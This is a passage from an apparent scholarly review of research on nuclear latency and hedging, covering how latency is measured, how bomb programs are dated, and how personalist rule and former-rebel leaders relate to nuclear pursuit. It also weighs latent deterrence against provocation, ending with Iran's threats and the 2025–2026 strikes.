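The documentation of their data, *v_clear_df*, covers 8,086 combinations of country and year. Besides industry and reactors, it lists enrichment, reprocessing, nuclear tests, submarines, and whether a state explored or pursued nuclear weapons. This is probably the best available summary of how far a country has come toward a bomb. It is less suitable for studying hedging, because a score that rises when a state pursues a bomb partly measures intent. A researcher who used it to test whether capability leads states to seek weapons could find a link simply because the score already counts the pursuit of weapons.

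### Estimating the time directly

Other researchers, mostly with technical backgrounds, have tried to estimate how many years a country would need to build a bomb. Sagan reviews three such studies. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that nine countries, including Japan and Sweden, had full access to the fissile material for a bomb and could make one within a year. They thought states with a reactor but no separated material would need four years, and all other states at least six. These were engineering estimates based on American experience. The estimate for Sweden looks much too short, because Sweden had never built a reprocessing plant.

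In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium bomb project into 196 tasks and estimated how long each would take. In their model, a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would need 216 weeks, about four years, to produce its first weapon. An article in War on the Rocks says that a state with enrichment or reprocessing technology might need "perhaps just a few months". Part of the difference comes from the quality of weapon Harney's team assumed. They allowed 24 weeks just to check the speed at which a gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, and a government that would accept a crude weapon could skip much of this work. They also assumed that the state had done no secret weapons work.

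The third study, by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in 2005, used the history of many countries. Eighteen were interested in centrifuge enrichment, and seven of them produced more than a few grams, after 14 years on average. Thirteen of 19 succeeded at reprocessing, after 10 years on average. Fourteen tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and none produced a significant amount. Sagan warns against using these averages for prediction, because they combine rich industrial countries with poor ones and early programs with later ones that faced stricter export controls. The averages do show how much work a state has already done by the time its first plant operates, which is a good reason to treat the plant as the main threshold.

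### What the measures leave out

These measures include little about skill. Romania is in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset with one plant, but its weapons program was run by the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu. She chose scientists largely by whether they would support her for the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Outsiders can also underestimate a badly run program. Iraq's was corrupt, yet inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that it was much closer to a bomb than the CIA had thought.

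Weaponization is missing mainly because outsiders can't see it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that it can happen in small or scattered laboratories, whereas making fissile material usually needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. So governments and inspectors watch the material. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make this monitoring harder by guiding less experienced staff through weapons design and, together with 3D printing, by making centrifuge parts easier to produce domestically. They also discuss the more skeptical view that states struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programs, but they think AI will spread more easily because so many people already use it.

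Leaving out weaponization distorts the comparison between Japan and Sweden. Any measure based on fissile material puts Japan today far ahead of Sweden in 1965. But official estimates were that Sweden would need five and a half years, and that Japan would need three to five to build a prototype warhead. The goals differ slightly, but the estimates suggest that a huge lead in material may save only a year or two if nobody has worked on the weapon.

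Delivery gets even less attention. Fuhrmann and Tkach don't record missiles or aircraft, which is reasonable for studying who could make one bomb, but not for studying who could threaten a distant enemy. There is also no common scale for comparing a Japanese space rocket with a Yugoslav laboratory.

Will is the hardest to measure, because it affects how fast a state moves toward a bomb as well as whether it does. In the 1960s President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt kept the country's nuclear weapons program small, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. A former officer explained that they had not wanted to create heroes. A list of plants or engineers would not reveal that motive. Sagan concludes that a general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera", since two states at the same technical level may take very different times to build a bomb. He recommends studying how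 politics changes the pace and how reaching each technical threshold affects politics.

Capability alone may not show whether a state is moving toward a bomb or away from one. In *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, Mattiacci and Jones (2016) used a statistical model in which states can move in either direction between having no program, pursuing a bomb and possessing one. They found that latency makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to abandon a program. They argue that a state with the technology gives up less by stopping, because it could restart easily. They also found that the international nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting a program but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up.

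Sweden only partly fits the first finding. It stopped when its capability was near its peak, but it could not have restarted easily without a reprocessing plant.

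## Do findings about bomb decisions hold for states that stop short?

Most statistical research on the spread of nuclear weapons depends on records of which states were pursuing a bomb and when. Mattiacci and Jones, for example, need such records to estimate how latency affects pursuit. This research has produced strong findings about the kinds of rulers who seek the bomb, but those findings apply to states like Japan and Sweden only if the records describe such states well.

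### How researchers date a bomb program

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the path to a weapon into three stages. A state explores the option when its leaders authorize a look at it, or when it links nuclear research to a defense agency that would oversee weapons work. It pursues a bomb when it makes an explicit effort to get one, and acquires one when it succeeds. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), the draft of a later article, lists updated dates for each country. The main alternative, *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006), records only whether a state had a weapons program and whether it had the bomb.

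Researchers turn these dates into a table with one row for each country in each year. They enter 1 if the state was pursuing a bomb that year and 0 if it was not, and they usually drop the country once it has a bomb. Other columns record features of the state, such as its wealth, neighbors and form of government. Researchers then use a statistical method called logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the odds that a state is pursuing a bomb in a given year.

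A slow program fills many rows with ones, so a government that is merely bad at building bombs can look unusually keen on them. Hazard models avoid this problem by removing a country as soon as it starts a program, which leaves only the yearly chance of starting. Way and Weeks use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the chance that a country with no program so far starts one in year t, and h₀(t) is that chance when all the country's features are zero. Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. If x₁ is 1 for a dictatorship and 0 for any other state, and b₁ is 0.7, a dictatorship is about twice as likely to start a program as an otherwise identical state, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

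States rarely start nuclear weapons programs. Way and Weeks count 17 starts using Singh and Way's dates and 15 using Jo and Gartzke's, in nearly 8,000 country-years between 1946 and 2009. With so few starts, one doubtful program can noticeably change a result.

Jo and Gartzke date the start of a nuclear weapons program to the year the state's highest decision maker authorized it. They can seldom find that year for a secret program, so they use the year the nuclear activities of a "suspect state" visibly increased. These activities include building or buying power reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. They date Iran's program to 1974, when Iran set up an atomic energy organization and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. They date North Korea's to 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon.

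Japan did most of these things openly between the 1960s and the 1990s, but it has no start date after 1945 because Jo and Gartzke do not regard it as a suspect. They are probably right, but the rule can date a program only after someone has decided that one existed, which is the hard part when the state is a hedger. Narang's examples of hedgers fall into almost every category the two lists allow.

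| Country | Type of hedger (Narang) | Singh and Way, updated | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Insurance | No entry | No program after 1945 |
| West Germany | Insurance | No entry | No program after 1945 |
| Sweden | Hard | Explored 1946–69 | Program 1946–69 |
| Switzerland | Hard | Explored 1946–70 | No program |
| Argentina | Technical | Explored 1968–77, pursued 1978–90 | Program 1976–90 |

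Jo and Gartzke date Sweden's program from 1946, when the defense research institute started gathering resources for it. No Swedish prime minister is known to have authorized a weapons program, so under their main rule Sweden should arguably have no start date. In a model that uses their list, all of Erlander's years of postponement count as 24 years of trying to get a bomb. Singh and Way's label, "explored", describes Sweden better, but in a study of pursuit alone Sweden is coded as zero every year, the same as a country without a reactor.

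### One large decision or many small ones?

Hymans (2006), in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues for studying a single decision, the choice to build a bomb. Hymans considers this choice a leap in the dark because no leader can confidently calculate its advantages and disadvantages. The political scientist Ole Holsti had listed five settings in which a leader's basic beliefs affect policy most: ambiguous situations, non-routine ones, decisions made at the top, surprises, and long-range planning. Hymans thinks the typical bomb decision fits at least four of them, with surprise the occasional exception.

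Hymans thinks the belief that matters is the leader's idea of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally stands compared with a particular rival. Leaders who think their nation has nothing in common with the rival feel fear when dealing with it, which makes the threat look larger and action more urgent. Leaders who think their nation is at least the rival's equal feel pride, which makes success look likely and foreign protection unwelcome. Hymans calls leaders who feel both "oppositional nationalists" and expects them to choose the bomb quickly, without much calculation. Such a leader's arrival is almost enough to produce a decision, provided the state has some nuclear experience, is in fairly intense contact with the rival, and is largely under the leader's control.

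Technical ability does not explain when governments decided to build a bomb in the four countries Hymans studied. Hymans estimates that France could have built one from 1950, India from 1958, and Argentina and Australia from 1961. France decided to build one in 1954 and India in 1998, while Argentina and Australia never did.

Those dates also show how hard it can be to identify the decision. Singh and Way's updated list has India pursuing a bomb from 1964 and possessing one from 1988, ten years before Hymans thinks it decided to build one. The list also has Argentina pursuing a bomb from 1978 to 1990 and Australia from 1961 to 1973, though Hymans finds no decision in either country. Hymans did intensive field research on these cases and still admits that his date for India is open to question.

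Hymans does not expect the theory to explain everything a nuclear-capable state does. Leaders also choose whether to develop their own nuclear technology, resist the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or seek an ally's protection. Hymans calls these choices "less revolutionary" than the decision to build a bomb and thinks ordinary political analysis will probably explain them better. A leader with pride but no fear might want an advanced nuclear industry for development or prestige, knowing that it keeps the option of a bomb open but not wanting to use that option.

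Hedging consists largely of these smaller choices, so Hymans's argument is a reason not to extend findings about bomb decisions to hedgers. The argument fits Japan well, since its capability grew through decisions about energy, but it fits Sweden less well because the officers who planned for 100 tactical weapons were not pursuing prestige or electricity.

Some work on nuclear explosives goes on without a leader's decision. According to Jo and Gartzke, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi canceled India's nuclear explosives project in 1966, but a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Center kept developing explosives from 1967 to 1971. Gandhi authorized a new project in 1972, and India exploded a device in 1974. Jo and Gartzke's codebook records no Indian program between the two decisions. This follows their rule but omits work that presumably made the 1974 test easier.

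### Why unconstrained rulers seek the bomb

For years, statistical studies found that a state's form of government hardly affected whether it sought nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that those studies had missed an effect by comparing democracies with all other states. They separated out personalist regimes, which are dictatorships whose leader is largely unconstrained by party, army or other institutions. Their 2012 draft describes the method in detail, though the published figures may differ.

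Way and Weeks think personalist rulers have more reason than other leaders to want a bomb. These rulers often fear foreign intervention, but they also fear coups, so a strong army is dangerous to them. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior Iraqi officers. Nuclear weapons offer protection against foreign intervention while leaving the new military power with scientists, who are less able than generals to stage a coup. Personalist rulers also face little domestic opposition to the cost. North Korea kept spending heavily on its program in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

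To measure personalism, Way and Weeks drew on information that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected about authoritarian regimes. They used eight yes-or-no questions:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favor?
- Do specialists on the country regard its top political body as a rubber stamp for the leader?
- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
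- If there is a ruling party, does the leader choose most of the members of its top body?
- Did the first leader's successor, or does the heir apparent, come from the same family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
- Has the leader disrupted the normal military hierarchy, or created new forces that are personally loyal?
- Has the regime killed, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or groups?
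- If the leader came from the military, has the officer corps lost its say in most decisions?

The score is the share of questions answered yes, and a regime counts as personalist if it scores above one half. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary but seldom matters, because most regimes score close to 0 or 1. The Soviet Union counts as personalist under Stalin but not under Khrushchev, and China counts under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin. For years after 1999, Way and Weeks used a similar classification by Joseph Wright, without the answers to the individual questions.

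Way and Weeks also tried to avoid controlling for too much. They think earlier studies made this mistake by controlling for military disputes and alliances, which partly result from a country's regime type. Doing so can hide some of the regime's effect, just as comparing only people in the same occupation would hide much of education's effect on income, because education helps people get into better-paid occupations. Their main measure of danger is the number of countries a state borders, which a dictator can't easily change. They added national capabilities and wealth in some versions of the analysis.

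The table gives their main results. The last three rows compare personalist regimes with all others, and the ranges cover four versions of each model. The odds come from converting the published coefficients.

| Measure | Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing a bomb: personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent pursuing a bomb: all others | 2.1% | 2.7% |
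| Odds of pursuing a bomb in a given year | 5 to 11 times higher | 6 to 26 times higher |
| Odds of exploring or pursuing | 3 to 10 times higher | – |
| Yearly chance of starting a program | 2.5 to 3.0 times as high | 2.4 to 3.2 times as high |

The figures for starting a program are the best guide to what rulers choose, because they don't count a ruler again for every year the program goes without producing a bomb. Libya, for example, pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one. Personalist regimes are still two to three times as likely as others to start a program, but the evidence is weaker, since only four of the eight estimates meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

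Estimates of the odds of pursuit vary so widely mainly because data on wealth are missing after 2000. Way and Weeks explain that adding wealth to the model removes nearly a decade of observations, including the last years before North Korea, a personalist regime, acquired the bomb. A few years of data can change the estimates this much, which is a reason not to take the largest ones literally.

Way and Weeks give two explanations for the earlier null results, and their own checks support the first better. First, a study that groups all dictatorships together would dilute the effect of personalism, because dictatorships that are not personalist were statistically indistinguishable from democracies. Second, controlling for rivalries or military disputes could hide the effect. But when Way and Weeks used those controls in place of borders, the effect became larger, so the controls can't have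 hidden it, at least in their data.

### Leaders who had been rebels

Regimes and leaders are hard to separate, since a personalist regime is by definition built around one person. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 individual leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. They asked whether each had taken part in an effort to overthrow a government before coming to power. They counted such efforts broadly, including Mao's civil war, de Gaulle's resistance to German occupation, and Nehru's nonviolent campaign against British rule.

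They argue that people who have fought for control of a state know how easily a government can fall. Such leaders value independence highly, distrust foreign promises of protection, and are used to taking risks and succeeding. This should make a bomb more attractive to them and an ally's guarantee less so.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that a former rebel has nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for other leaders in the same circumstances. Both figures are high because the calculation assumes the leader has spent no time in office without a program. Across the whole sample, leaders pursued a bomb in only 3.1 percent of observations. The ratio of about six to one between the groups is therefore more informative than either percentage.

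Fuhrmann and Horowitz list 41 leaders who pursued the bomb, of whom 29 had been rebels. Nearly half of those 29 led France or Yugoslavia. France had seven leaders between 1954 and 1959, all of whom count as rebels. Yugoslavia's single program accounts for six more, because the country changed its head of state every year in the 1980s. Probably none of those six made the decision to pursue the bomb, since Jo and Gartzke date the program to 1982, when Admiral Branko Mamula became defense secretary. The overall result hardly changes when Fuhrmann and Horowitz leave out all French leaders, and it also holds when they analyze only the start of programs.

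When Fuhrmann and Horowitz include both a leader's rebel experience and personalist rule in the same model, rebel experience keeps a strong effect, while the effect of personalist rule is significant only at the 10 percent level. Some of the difference between regimes may therefore come from the kind of people who create them.

No Japanese or Swedish leader is on the list of 41. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that none of Japan's leaders since the 1950s had been rebels and that they generally trusted the United States to defend the country. This is consistent with the theory, which is about why Japan did not seek a bomb, not why it built up so much of the capability for one. For West Germany in 1974, when Helmut Schmidt became chancellor, their model gives a 28 percent chance of a bomb program under Schmidt and 76 percent under an otherwise identical leader with a rebel past. Both estimates are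 for starting a bomb program, which West Germany never did, and do not cover its existing policy of keeping that option open.

### What a clear outcome makes possible

Sweden raises the same problem. In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data, Erlander scores zero throughout, although Sweden spent much of that time working out how to build a weapon. A leader who keeps the option open for 20 years is thus in the same comparison group as leaders who never thought about the bomb. If constrained governments are the most likely to hedge, these zeros could make them look less interested in nuclear weapons than they were.

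The main reply is that having a bomb differs substantially from not having one. Hymans argues that India's and Pakistan's open tests in 1998 would not have shaken South Asia as they did if little had changed. He is answering scholars who had claimed that the tests made little substantive difference because both countries already possessed "virtual" arsenals. Disarmament proposals support the same point. If the nuclear powers took their weapons apart and kept only the ability to rebuild them, everyone would regard it as a strategic revolution, so the opposite step must be large as well.

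A definite outcome also makes it possible to disprove a theory. Way and Weeks tested theirs on two lists of dates drawn up by different people, and either could have contradicted it. Fuhrmann and Horowitz chose a list that excludes doubtful cases in Argentina, Egypt, Syria and Taiwan. This made their theory harder to confirm, because nearly all of those cases occurred under leaders who were former rebels. Research on hedging has no comparable list, so a claim that a state was hedging is harder to disprove.

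This is a good defense of the studies as research on which states seek a bomb. It gives less support for applying the results to hedgers, because the agreement between lists comes mainly from states that appear in both, such as China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The lists differ on the hedgers, which are too few to change the overall result much.

Way and Weeks come closest to testing hedgers when they count exploring as well as pursuing. Personalism still has a clear but smaller effect. Because they group explorers with pursuers, the pursuers could account for most of that effect. Only six countries on Singh and Way's updated list explored the option without ever pursuing it: Algeria, Indonesia, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Two of them, Sweden and Switzerland, were democracies and explored for a combined 49 years. An estimate for exploring alone might show little effect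 of personalism, or even a negative one.

The findings may still help predict which hedgers will go further. If personalist rulers and former rebels are more likely to start bomb programs, a latent state should become more dangerous when one of them takes power. That seems plausible, but most of the states in these samples could not have built a bomb at all. Even after Way and Weeks remove countries with very small economies, 145 remain, several times the number that ever had latency. A better test would include only states that already had an enrichment or reprocessing plant and compare those that came under a personalist ruler with those that did not.

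### Does personal rule also produce latency?

*When personalism matters* (2024, in print 2026), an article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, extends the argument about personalism to states without the bomb. It combines Way and Weeks's measure of personalism with Fuhrmann and Tkach's latency dataset for 1945 to 2000.

For an otherwise average state, the estimated probability of pursuing latency in a given year rises from 0.053 to 0.099 under a personalist regime, an increase of about 87 percent. The difference remains when the model compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as location. The other variables in the main model are land borders, population, national capabilities and wealth.

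The article calls this outcome the pursuit of latency, but it measures whether a state operated an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which a government may want only for fuel. The measure counts every year of operation, so it also mixes the decision to build a plant with how long the plant stayed open. The result is therefore about capability and is not direct evidence about hedging as a policy.

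The larger problem is that many personalist rulers wanted a bomb, and building one domestically requires such a plant. Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Kim Il-sung's North Korea were seeking weapons. The model of latency does not control for an active weapons program, so its result could be Way and Weeks's result measured at an earlier stage, with plants standing in for bomb programs. *When personalism matters* allows for this by suggesting that latency is most likely a stepping stone to nuclear weapons, and it leaves open whether personalist rulers ever want latency for its own sake.

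How the article codes nuclear-armed states may also affect the estimate. It counts a state as not latent once it has the bomb, even though the state probably still runs large plants. If those years remain in the sample, the United States, Britain and France together contribute well over a hundred years coded as not latent, all from democracies. That would make states without personalist rulers look less inclined to run such plants than they are.

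A reanalysis of the existing data could largely settle these questions. It would exclude nuclear-armed states, model the start of a country's first plant instead of every year of operation, and treat plants in states with a weapons program as a separate outcome from plants in states without one. It would run the estimates once with Singh and Way's dates and once with Jo and Gartzke's, because the lists disagree about states like Sweden. If personalism predicted only plants in states with a weapons program, the finding would concern the pursuit of bombs. If it also predicted plants in states without one, personalist rulers would seem to want the capability for other reasons as well. The group without weapons programs might be too small for a firm answer, since few countries ever had latency and most were not personalist.

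Identifying hedging would still require evidence of what governments intended. Narang's theory suggests that personalism may make hedging less likely, even if it leads to more plants. Hard hedgers hold back because their leaders can't agree on a bomb. A personalist ruler needs hardly anyone's agreement, so he or she should move more quickly from wanting a bomb to trying to get one.

### Latent states and military disputes

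*When personalism matters* also tests whether latent states start more militarized disputes, which begin when one state threatens or uses force against another. It counts each direction separately, so a dispute that Iraq starts with Kuwait is separate from one that Kuwait starts with Iraq. In an average case, the chance that a state starts a dispute with a given country in a given year is about 0.015 percent without latency and 0.021 percent with it. That is an increase of about 40 percent, but both chances are tiny because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about.

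The increase depends on who rules. *When personalism matters* argues that latency makes rulers bolder because they believe it will protect them from retaliation. Voters or ministers might question that belief in a democracy, but in a personalist regime even intelligence officials may be afraid to bring the ruler bad news. In the statistical model, latency has a detectable effect on starting disputes only in states that score above about 0.66 on the personalism index, and that effect is significant only at the 10 percent level. In one of the additional checks, it narrowly misses even that level.

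The article does control for weapons programs here, but the control removes only the average effect of having a program across all kinds of regime. If personalist rulers with a program are especially aggressive, that extra aggression can still show up as an effect of latency. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which the article gives as a possible example, has this problem because Iraq was trying to build a bomb at the time. Excluding every state with an active program would be a simple way to test how much of the result depends on such cases.

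*When personalism matters* presents its result partly as an answer to Benjamin Jones, Eleonora Mattiacci and Timothy Nordstrom, who had looked at leaders' attitudes instead of the limits on their power. They scored leaders' willingness to use force by combining evidence about background, psychology and ideology. In states without latency, hawkish leaders were more likely than dovish ones to start disputes, but in latent states the difference was not significant. Latency was associated with more disputes under both kinds of leader.

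They had expected latency to encourage hawks more than doves. Afterward, they suggested that other countries may be more careful around a hawk with latency, which leaves fewer occasions for a fight, or that hawks are already so willing to use force that latency adds little. Either could be true, but they did not test the two separately. They also describe substantial uncertainty about latent states. With so few such states, a real difference between hawks and doves could easily go undetected.

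The two studies are compatible, because a hawkish prime minister may have to persuade a cabinet and a personalist ruler does not. It is reasonable to expect the most disputes from hawks whom nobody can restrain. But neither study isolates states that stopped short of seeking a bomb. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom account for whether a state kept its plants secret, but not for whether it was trying to build a weapon, so their measure of latency groups Japan with Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

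## Does stopping short of the bomb protect a state or invite attack?

According to the theory of latent deterrence, a state that could soon have a nuclear weapon can discourage attack with the prospect of a bomb. The opposing theory, provocation, holds that rivals who expect a bomb will impose sanctions or destroy the state's nuclear plants while they still can. Both theories start from the same capability, so an observer can't predict from that alone how rivals will respond.

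### How an unbuilt bomb might deter

Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, is the fullest account of latent deterrence. Its first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways such deterrence could work.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons, not to use them. In 1961 Gamal Abdel Nasser said Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A state can also make this threat to a friendly country. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) gives the example of Spain, which in 1973 showed the American secretary of state a study indicating it could build a bomb quickly. Spain was not yet in NATO and wanted more protection.

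In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, seems to have had this in mind in 2005. He said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbors would see that attacking it "would be foolhardy".

Deterrence by doubt relies on an enemy's fear that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. Iraq had none, though it had started a crash program to make one by that April. Despite this doubt, the American-led coalition attacked and freed Kuwait in four days.

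All three depend on a punishment that comes late, if at all. An attacker may not think that far ahead, or may give little weight to harm that will fall on a successor. It may also expect to wreck the program or overthrow the government before any bomb is ready. Carrying out the threat is also risky for the state that makes it, since building a bomb could bring sanctions and drive away its friends.

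It is easier to see how stopping short of the bomb could invite attack than how it could protect a state, because a rival that expects a bomb has a reason to act early. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the strike by saying that "another Holocaust would have happened" without it (Berenji 2025, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*).

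Allies can expect pressure too. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador urged Washington to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea was risking American protection for a plant that might one day have helped replace it.

### Two statistical answers

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested the two theories on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000. They added their measure of latency (at least one working plant and no bomb) to an existing model of which states start militarized disputes with which others. With the other variables held at their averages, a latent state was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute.

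Latent states were also 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this link was no longer statistically significant when Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active bomb programs, such as Iraq's before 1991. Those programs were themselves associated with more aggression. The apparent protection for latent states remained after this adjustment.

Fuhrmann and Tkach called these findings far from definitive and did not claim that latency caused the protection. Fuhrmann later argued that latency deters only when the stakes are high, because nobody expects a state to build a bomb over a minor quarrel. His example is a brief Russian violation of Japanese airspace in January 2006, which the standard dataset counts as a militarized dispute. If latency can't deter such incidents, a drop of nearly 40 percent across disputes of every size seems too large for latency alone to explain. Other features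 of latent states that the model doesn't capture may explain part of it.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded nearly the opposite, that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also measured latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but examined a variety of military and bargaining outcomes, while Fuhrmann and Tkach examined only one. The wider range matters because a list of military disputes omits other forms of pressure, such as economic sanctions. A latent state could face fewer armed threats from its neighbors but more economic pressure from a great power.

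Part of the disagreement is also about what standard latency should meet. Mehta and Whitlark write that latency does not broadly substitute for an operational arsenal, which could be true even if latency deters a little. But they also conclude that latency by itself brings few security benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a 40 percent reduction. Since the two teams used similar measures and got such different answers, the effect is probably either small or dependent on circumstances that an average doesn't show.

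Neither result is much evidence about preventive strikes, because a handful of bombings will barely change an average taken over many thousands of uneventful years. A latent state could therefore be safer from ordinary disputes and still be more likely to suffer one devastating attack.

### How close is close enough?

Fuhrmann came to think that earlier studies, including the one with Tkach, were wrong to look for a yes or no. His book argues that latent deterrence can work under three conditions:

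- **Known ability to make fissile material.** This shortens the wait for a bomb. Because the plants are expensive and politically costly, it also suggests that the government is serious about keeping the option.
- **High stakes.** Rivals must believe that the state would accept the cost of building a bomb.
- **Restraint.** Rivals must also believe that the state won't build one if they leave it alone. Otherwise they gain nothing by holding back.

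Fuhrmann calls a program unrestrained when leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to reverse course. In 20 case studies and statistical models, he found that states with restrained programs and the relevant plants had fewer crises and closer foreign policy alignment with their rivals. Those rivals were also less likely to seek nuclear weapons. States with unrestrained programs got less reliable protection and ran a greater risk of preventive attack. Even under good conditions, the theory predicts that the benefits may be small and inconsistent.

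In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied bargaining rather than defense, specifically when a state can win concessions from Washington by threatening to build a bomb. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A state with too little can't make its threat believable, while one with too much can't convince the United States that it will refrain from building a bomb in return for concessions. The best position is roughly where a state can produce fissile material but has not gone much further.

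Fuhrmann agrees that reassurance is essential but thinks that being closer to a bomb is generally better. In his view, even an advanced state can show restraint by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on nuclear explosives. The two therefore disagree about whether a state very close to a bomb can still convince its enemies that it will stop there. Iran in early 2025 is the closest historical test of this question.

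### Iran's threats, 2021 to 2025

Iran bargained successfully with its latency in the 2015 nuclear agreement, accepting limits on its program in exchange for relief from sanctions. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran tried to use its program as leverage again. It began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 percent in 2021, and an article in War on the Rocks suggests it hoped to push Washington back into the agreement or into a new one. In 2023 it got an informal understanding that left its oil exports largely free of American sanctions, but no new agreement. This fits Volpe's argument, because Iran had far more capability than in 2015 and got less for it.

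In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) examines how Iran used its nuclear threshold position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst on Iran, relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with officials, so the account of what Iranian leaders believed is partly inference.

At first their strategy seemed to work. In November 2023 and March 2024 the United States talked its European partners out of censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its program. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, was asked on television whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. He answered that Iran already had the deterrence it needed.

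In April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of guarding Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them would make it rethink its nuclear doctrine. Other officials gave similar warnings over the following weeks. According to Brewer, Iranian officials had never before threatened to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed a particular line. When Israel retaliated, it struck air defenses that protected a nuclear site but not the site itself, so Iranian leaders had some reason to think the threat had worked.

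Their position soon got worse. In June 2024 the European governments insisted on censuring Iran, and Washington went along. By late October Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran counted on to retaliate for any attack. It had also destroyed Iran's best air defenses and much of its capacity to make missile fuel.

Iranian officials mostly stopped threatening to build a bomb, even though Iran had lost its other defenses. Brewer infers that they had come to believe the threat would invite an attack and force them either to build a bomb or to back down. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists were secretly doing computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives work that could shorten the path to a weapon, and American and Israeli intelligence noticed. So while Iranian officials kept quiet about the option in public, the secret work gave Iran's enemies new reason to suspect that it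 was about to build a bomb.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and scientists it linked to weapons work. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, describes how American B-2 bombers joined the attack on the night of 21 June, hitting the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz with bombs designed for deeply buried targets. American forces also struck tunnels at Isfahan.

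Before the war, Fuhrmann had argued that working enrichment plants make a preventive strike less attractive, because they tend to be scattered and well protected, bombing them may spread radioactive material, and the knowledge survives. He was right that destroying the program would be hard. The strikes set it back but did not eliminate the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, much of it in tunnels too deep for American bombs. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kilograms on the day Israel attacked, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States attacked despite the difficulty of destroying the program, evidently because they were willing to settle for a delay.

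A much larger American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Azodi recounts in *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* that it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* that it hit nuclear facilities again. Brewer describes the campaign's aims as toppling the government and destroying Iran's conventional forces.

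The 2026 war is harder to explain by provocation alone. Iran no longer had a quick route to a bomb, so if nuclear capability were the main cause of the attacks, one would expect the second to be smaller. Brewer points instead to Iran's weakness, mass protests early in the year, and fears that it was rebuilding its military. Iran's surviving uranium still gave its enemies a nuclear reason to worry, but they also had an opportunity to attack that they had lacked before.

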